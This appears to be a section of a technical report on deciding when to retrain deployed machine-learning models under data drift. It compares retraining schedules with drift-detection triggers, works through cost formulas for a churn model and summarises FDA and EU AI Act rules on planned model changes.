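UPF (Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster) predicts the error of current and future models from when each was trained, when it will be used and how much the data have shifted. It retrains if doing so lowers the 95th percentile of the predicted total cost. UPF had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets tested (five real and two synthetic), and CARA did slightly better on the other, flight delays. On the electricity data, when the retraining cost was low, UPF retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy. When the retraining cost was high, UPF almost never retrained, and its total cost was nearly the same as the oracle's. ADWIN retrained about once in both cases because it does not take the retraining cost into account.

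UPF learned from only about seven past periods, which makes it practical for a recently deployed system. But it relies on the future resembling the past. It can forecast how a model's performance will decline as customers' habits slowly change, but not when an edge will disappear from the causal graph for the first time.

Other teams have a fixed budget for retraining instead of a penalty for each update. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) tracks use of this budget as a running debt. Suppose each update uses 1 unit of resources and the budget is 0.1 units per time step. An update adds 1 to the debt and every step subtracts 0.1, so the debt from one update clears after nine further steps without another. The policy updates the model when the estimated gain, multiplied by a tuning constant, is at least the current debt plus 0.4. It can therefore react at once to a sudden loss,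 but needs a larger estimated gain if it has recently updated.

Average resource use provably approaches the budget over a long run, provided that drift is bounded and the estimate of the gain from updating is perfect. The experiments estimated this gain simply, from how far the current loss exceeds the lowest loss so far and how much it has just risen. On images whose style changed over time, the policy had higher accuracy than periodic updating under every drift pattern. With random spikes of drift, the policy reached 73% accuracy on one dataset, against 55% for periodic updating. With slow waves of drift on another dataset, the figures were 65.0% and 63.5%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Timing seems to matter most when changes are sudden.

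The churn model shows a weakness in the simple estimate. Even after successful retraining, the error stays 0.329 above its former minimum because the information from contacts is gone. The policy would treat this gap as a possible gain and keep using its budget on updates that cannot help.

Researchers have also tried to learn the trigger. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) used a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from rewards which action suits which situation, to decide when to update a model on a stream of flight delays. It updated in about 1.6% of periods and achieved an F1 score of 0.207, compared with 0.172 for a schedule that updated in 10% of periods. It also outperformed a schedule with a similar number of updates and tolerated label delays of up to ten batches.

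This is weak evidence for learned triggers, because the underlying classifier was hardly better than chance under every policy. About 17.5% of flights were late, so labelling every flight as late would have given an F1 score of 0.298, higher than any policy achieved.

### Schedules against triggers

Dasari compared four simpler policies in 3,933 simulated runs: retraining periodically, retraining when the recent error rate passed a threshold, retraining when ADWIN signalled a change in the errors, and never retraining. The runs used a synthetic stream and two real datasets, on network intrusions and loan defaults. Each stream allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. In the main runs, training and deployment took 11 to 520 time steps, during which the old model kept making predictions and no new retraining could start.

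Drift began halfway through each stream and was abrupt, gradual or recurring. Dasari also injected these patterns into the real data. The deployed model made a small update after every labelled case in half of the experimental conditions and stayed frozen between retrainings in the rest. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, after the drift began.

| Data and type of model | Never retrain | Periodic | Error threshold | ADWIN |
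|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, incremental | 77.4 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Intrusions, incremental | 96.0 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.1 |
| Loans, incremental | 71.5 | 70.2 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic, frozen | 50.5 | 65.8 | 61.1 | 58.1 |
| Intrusions, frozen | 28.7 | 84.4 | 75.8 | 71.2 |
| Loans, frozen | 48.9 | 70.4 | 66.7 | 69.2 |

With incremental updates, the choice of policy made almost no difference. Dasari counted a difference as practically significant if it exceeded two percentage points and half a standard deviation, and none of the 54 comparisons between policies did. The model had already adapted by the time a policy triggered a full retraining. On the loan data, full retraining was slightly harmful because it discarded accumulated knowledge and trained a new model on a small recent sample. Extending the delay to 2,050 steps did not change the result.

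On the synthetic data, 44 of the 54 comparisons with frozen models were practically significant, and the type of drift affected the ranking.

| Drift | Never retrain | Periodic | Error threshold | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 48.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Gradual | 50.1 | 71.2 | 61.4 | 55.2 |
| Recurring | 52.5 | 56.0 | 60.1 | 57.8 |

The periodic policy's lead under abrupt and gradual drift remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Under recurring drift, where the system switched between two states every 1,000 steps, both triggers did better than the periodic policy because they tended to fire soon after a switch. But the error threshold's lead of about four points was not significant after correction (p = 0.14).

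The triggers did worse mainly because they used their limited retrainings at the wrong times. The error threshold used between 66% and 77% of its retrainings before the drift, in response to noise. With the shortest of the main delays, it had none left afterwards. A longer delay helped because it blocked many of these early retrainings. Under abrupt drift, accuracy rose from 49.3% with the shortest delay to 71.7% with the longest. The same threshold also behaved very differently on different random streams. In one calibration exercise, it used all five retrainings before the drift on two streams and all five after the drift on a third.

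ADWIN triggered retraining too rarely. Under gradual drift, it used only 30% of its budget because the error rate never rose sharply enough to separate an older window from a newer one. Delays made this worse by blocking some of its few signals. In the slowest setting, delays also effectively halved the periodic policy's budget. The policy scheduled 20 retrainings in 10,000 steps, or one every 500, but each took 520 steps, so every second one was skipped.

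The schedule may also have succeeded because it retrains again later, when more of the recent data come from the new conditions. A trigger that fires immediately after a change trains its new model mostly on old records. Dasari did not test this explanation separately.

Dasari also screened and rejected the fraud dataset mentioned earlier, in which 190 of 428 features shifted without a consistent loss of performance. A trigger based on feature shifts would have caused retraining with little or no benefit. ADWIN, which monitors errors, did no better. Because fraud is so rare, the error rate fluctuated strongly, and in 51 of 54 calibration settings ADWIN used up its whole budget on false alarms before the drift.

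These results make a good case for retraining a frozen model on a schedule by default, and they agree with Gower-Winter and colleagues' earlier finding that regularly retrained forests outperformed drift detectors. They are weaker evidence about a service like the one in the running example, because Dasari used only a linear classifier and every label arrived immediately after the prediction. If labels arrive months late, incremental updates are months late too. The results for each real dataset come from only three streams. None of the triggers used a causal graph, so the experiments do not show whether a causal trigger would beat a schedule.

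### What a causal trigger would have to add

A schedule is hard to beat when retraining is cheap, because the operator can simply retrain more often. Suppose harmful changes occur at a rate of r per month and each causes an avertable loss of ℓ per month until the next retraining. A schedule with an interval of T months then has an average monthly cost of

c/T + rℓT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/(rℓ)). If the edge from churn risk to contacts disappears once every 50 months, the best interval is about 13 months and the cost is $157 a month. With 100 times as many customers, the loss per month would be 100 times as large, but the best schedule would cost only ten times as much.

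A trigger that promptly caught every such change would lead to one retraining every 50 months, at an average cost of $20 a month. Spending $200 to investigate a false alarm every ten months would bring the total to about $40 a month. The trigger would save roughly $115 a month, which probably would not cover the cost of building and running the monitor for a small service with one model.

The saving also depends on avoiding the mistakes in Dasari's experiments. The trigger must not fire when the system is stable, which requires the calibration described earlier. To detect slow changes, it must accumulate evidence against a fixed reference, as CUSUM does, instead of waiting for a sharp contrast between recent windows. It must also allow a second retraining once more data from the new conditions are available.

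A causal trigger could help most in situations about which a retraining schedule has no information. The trigger can ignore a price rise that leaves the model's error unchanged, prevent retraining on damaged records, and use changes in the features to detect a harmful change before labels arrive. A fair experiment would therefore add harmless changes, pipeline faults and late labels to Dasari's design, give every policy the same budget, and run the causal trigger on a learned graph that contains errors. If labels arrive immediately and all changes are harmful, a causal trigger has little room to outperform an incremental update that takes little compute.

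### A combined policy

A monitor will miss some changes, so using causal alarms alongside a retraining schedule is safer than replacing the schedule with them. The schedule then sets a minimum retraining frequency. If the alarms catch 80% of harmful changes, the schedule has to cover only the remaining 20%, and the interval given by the formula above increases from 13 months to about 29. A service should start with a shorter interval because its operators do not yet know how many changes the monitor misses.

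Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested a related policy on 1.35 million US loans. Each year, the policy compared the features with those of recent years and checked the model's measured performance. It recalibrated the model after moderate drift if the predicted probabilities had become inaccurate, and retrained it after severe drift. At a cost of 5 per retraining and 1 per recalibration, the policy cost 12 over nine years, apparently including 5 for the initial training. Retraining every year cost 45.

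The selective policy had a mean AUC of 0.641, compared with 0.661 for yearly retraining and 0.608 for no updates. It kept about 62% of the benefit for 27% of the cost. This is encouraging, but Rahman and Tabassum chose the drift thresholds using the same nine years on which they reported the results, so the policy would probably perform less well on new data. They also made each year's outcomes available before the next year began, although a borrower may default years after taking out a loan. The policy also retrains after any severe drift in the features, even if performance has not suffered. A causal graph could help avoid such unnecessary retraining.

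For the churn service, a workable policy could have six steps.

1. Retrain at a fixed interval, and make sure that training and deployment take less time than the interval.
2. After a causal alarm, confirm the change on new customers and identify the mechanism. Bring the next retraining forward if the expected gain until its scheduled date exceeds the cost.
3. Postpone retraining if the records are faulty or someone may have manipulated them. If an alarm concerns a harmless change, leave the schedule as it is.
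4. Train the new model on records that fit the current conditions, and wait if there are too few.
5. Test the new model against the deployed one before release, then give it to a small share of customers first.
6. Keep a way back to a model that is known to work, and decide in advance what would trigger its use.

A veto needs a time limit because the diagnosis behind it may be wrong. As shown earlier, two changes with different effects on the model can produce exactly the same features. Independent evidence, such as a log of the failed join, justifies a longer delay than a statistical attribution alone. If nobody has confirmed the fault after, say, two months, the scheduled retraining should go ahead on records that predate the suspected fault.

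As shown earlier, larger models need more new records. After the edge disappears, a churn model that relearns the weights of usage and contacts from 20 newly labelled customers has an expected error of about 1.12. With 100 customers, the error falls to about 1.02, close to the best possible 1.000. Both retrained models are better than the old one.

Before release, the service should test the new model on labelled customers from the new conditions whom it has not used for training. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 90 such customers to have an 80% chance of showing that the new model is better if the edge has disappeared, and about 200 if the effect of usage has halved. Until labels are available, the service can test the model on old records with contacts redrawn from their current distribution. This checks the new model's calculations, but it relies on the same diagnosis that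 led to the retraining, so the service should repeat the test when labels arrive.

Going back to the old model makes sense if the alarm was false or the old conditions have returned. If the new model fails because of a software fault while the edge is still missing, the old model is a poor fallback. The simple formula −0.8U is a better one because it works equally well with or without the edge, and the service can keep it ready.

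The monitor also needs a new reference after each accepted change. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) shows how a missed change can hide later ones. Suppose average churn risk is 0 for 100 customers and 1 for the next 100. If the monitor misses this change, its reference average becomes 0.5. If the true average then moves to 0.5, it matches the reference, and the monitor misses the second change too.

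Gafni and colleagues nevertheless argue against trying to detect every change, because small or short-lived ones do little harm. Their algorithm estimates an average that jumps at unknown times and discards old data only when the evidence for a jump passes a slowly rising threshold. They prove that its total squared error is close to the lowest that any method can guarantee in the worst case. The result covers a single average with a known noise scale, so it doesn't extend directly to a causal graph. But it supports the cost rule's implication that an operator can reasonably ignore some real changes.

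### Changes planned in advance

In regulated fields, an operator may need approval before releasing a retrained model. A US manufacturer of medical devices generally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly modifying an approved device. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, manufacturers can use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to avoid a new submission for each significant change.

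The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable. It contains recommendations, and manufacturers can propose other approaches.

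The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published its own guidance on predetermined change control plans for software. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the guidance aims to bring national rules closer together. Generative AI may need further rules, and the FDA (2026) asked in August for comments on how to evaluate devices that use it and monitor them after release.

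The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness but not ordinary churn prediction. Providers must assess whether such a system conforms to the Act before putting it on the market, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems take effect in stages.

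The combined policy suits this kind of advance description. A hospital supplier could specify which alarms trigger retraining, which records to retrain on, what test the new model must pass and which model is the fallback. It could also include a plan to remove a particular input if that input's link to the outcome disappears. It could not describe in advance a new input for a cause that nobody had yet recorded, so adding one would probably need a new review.
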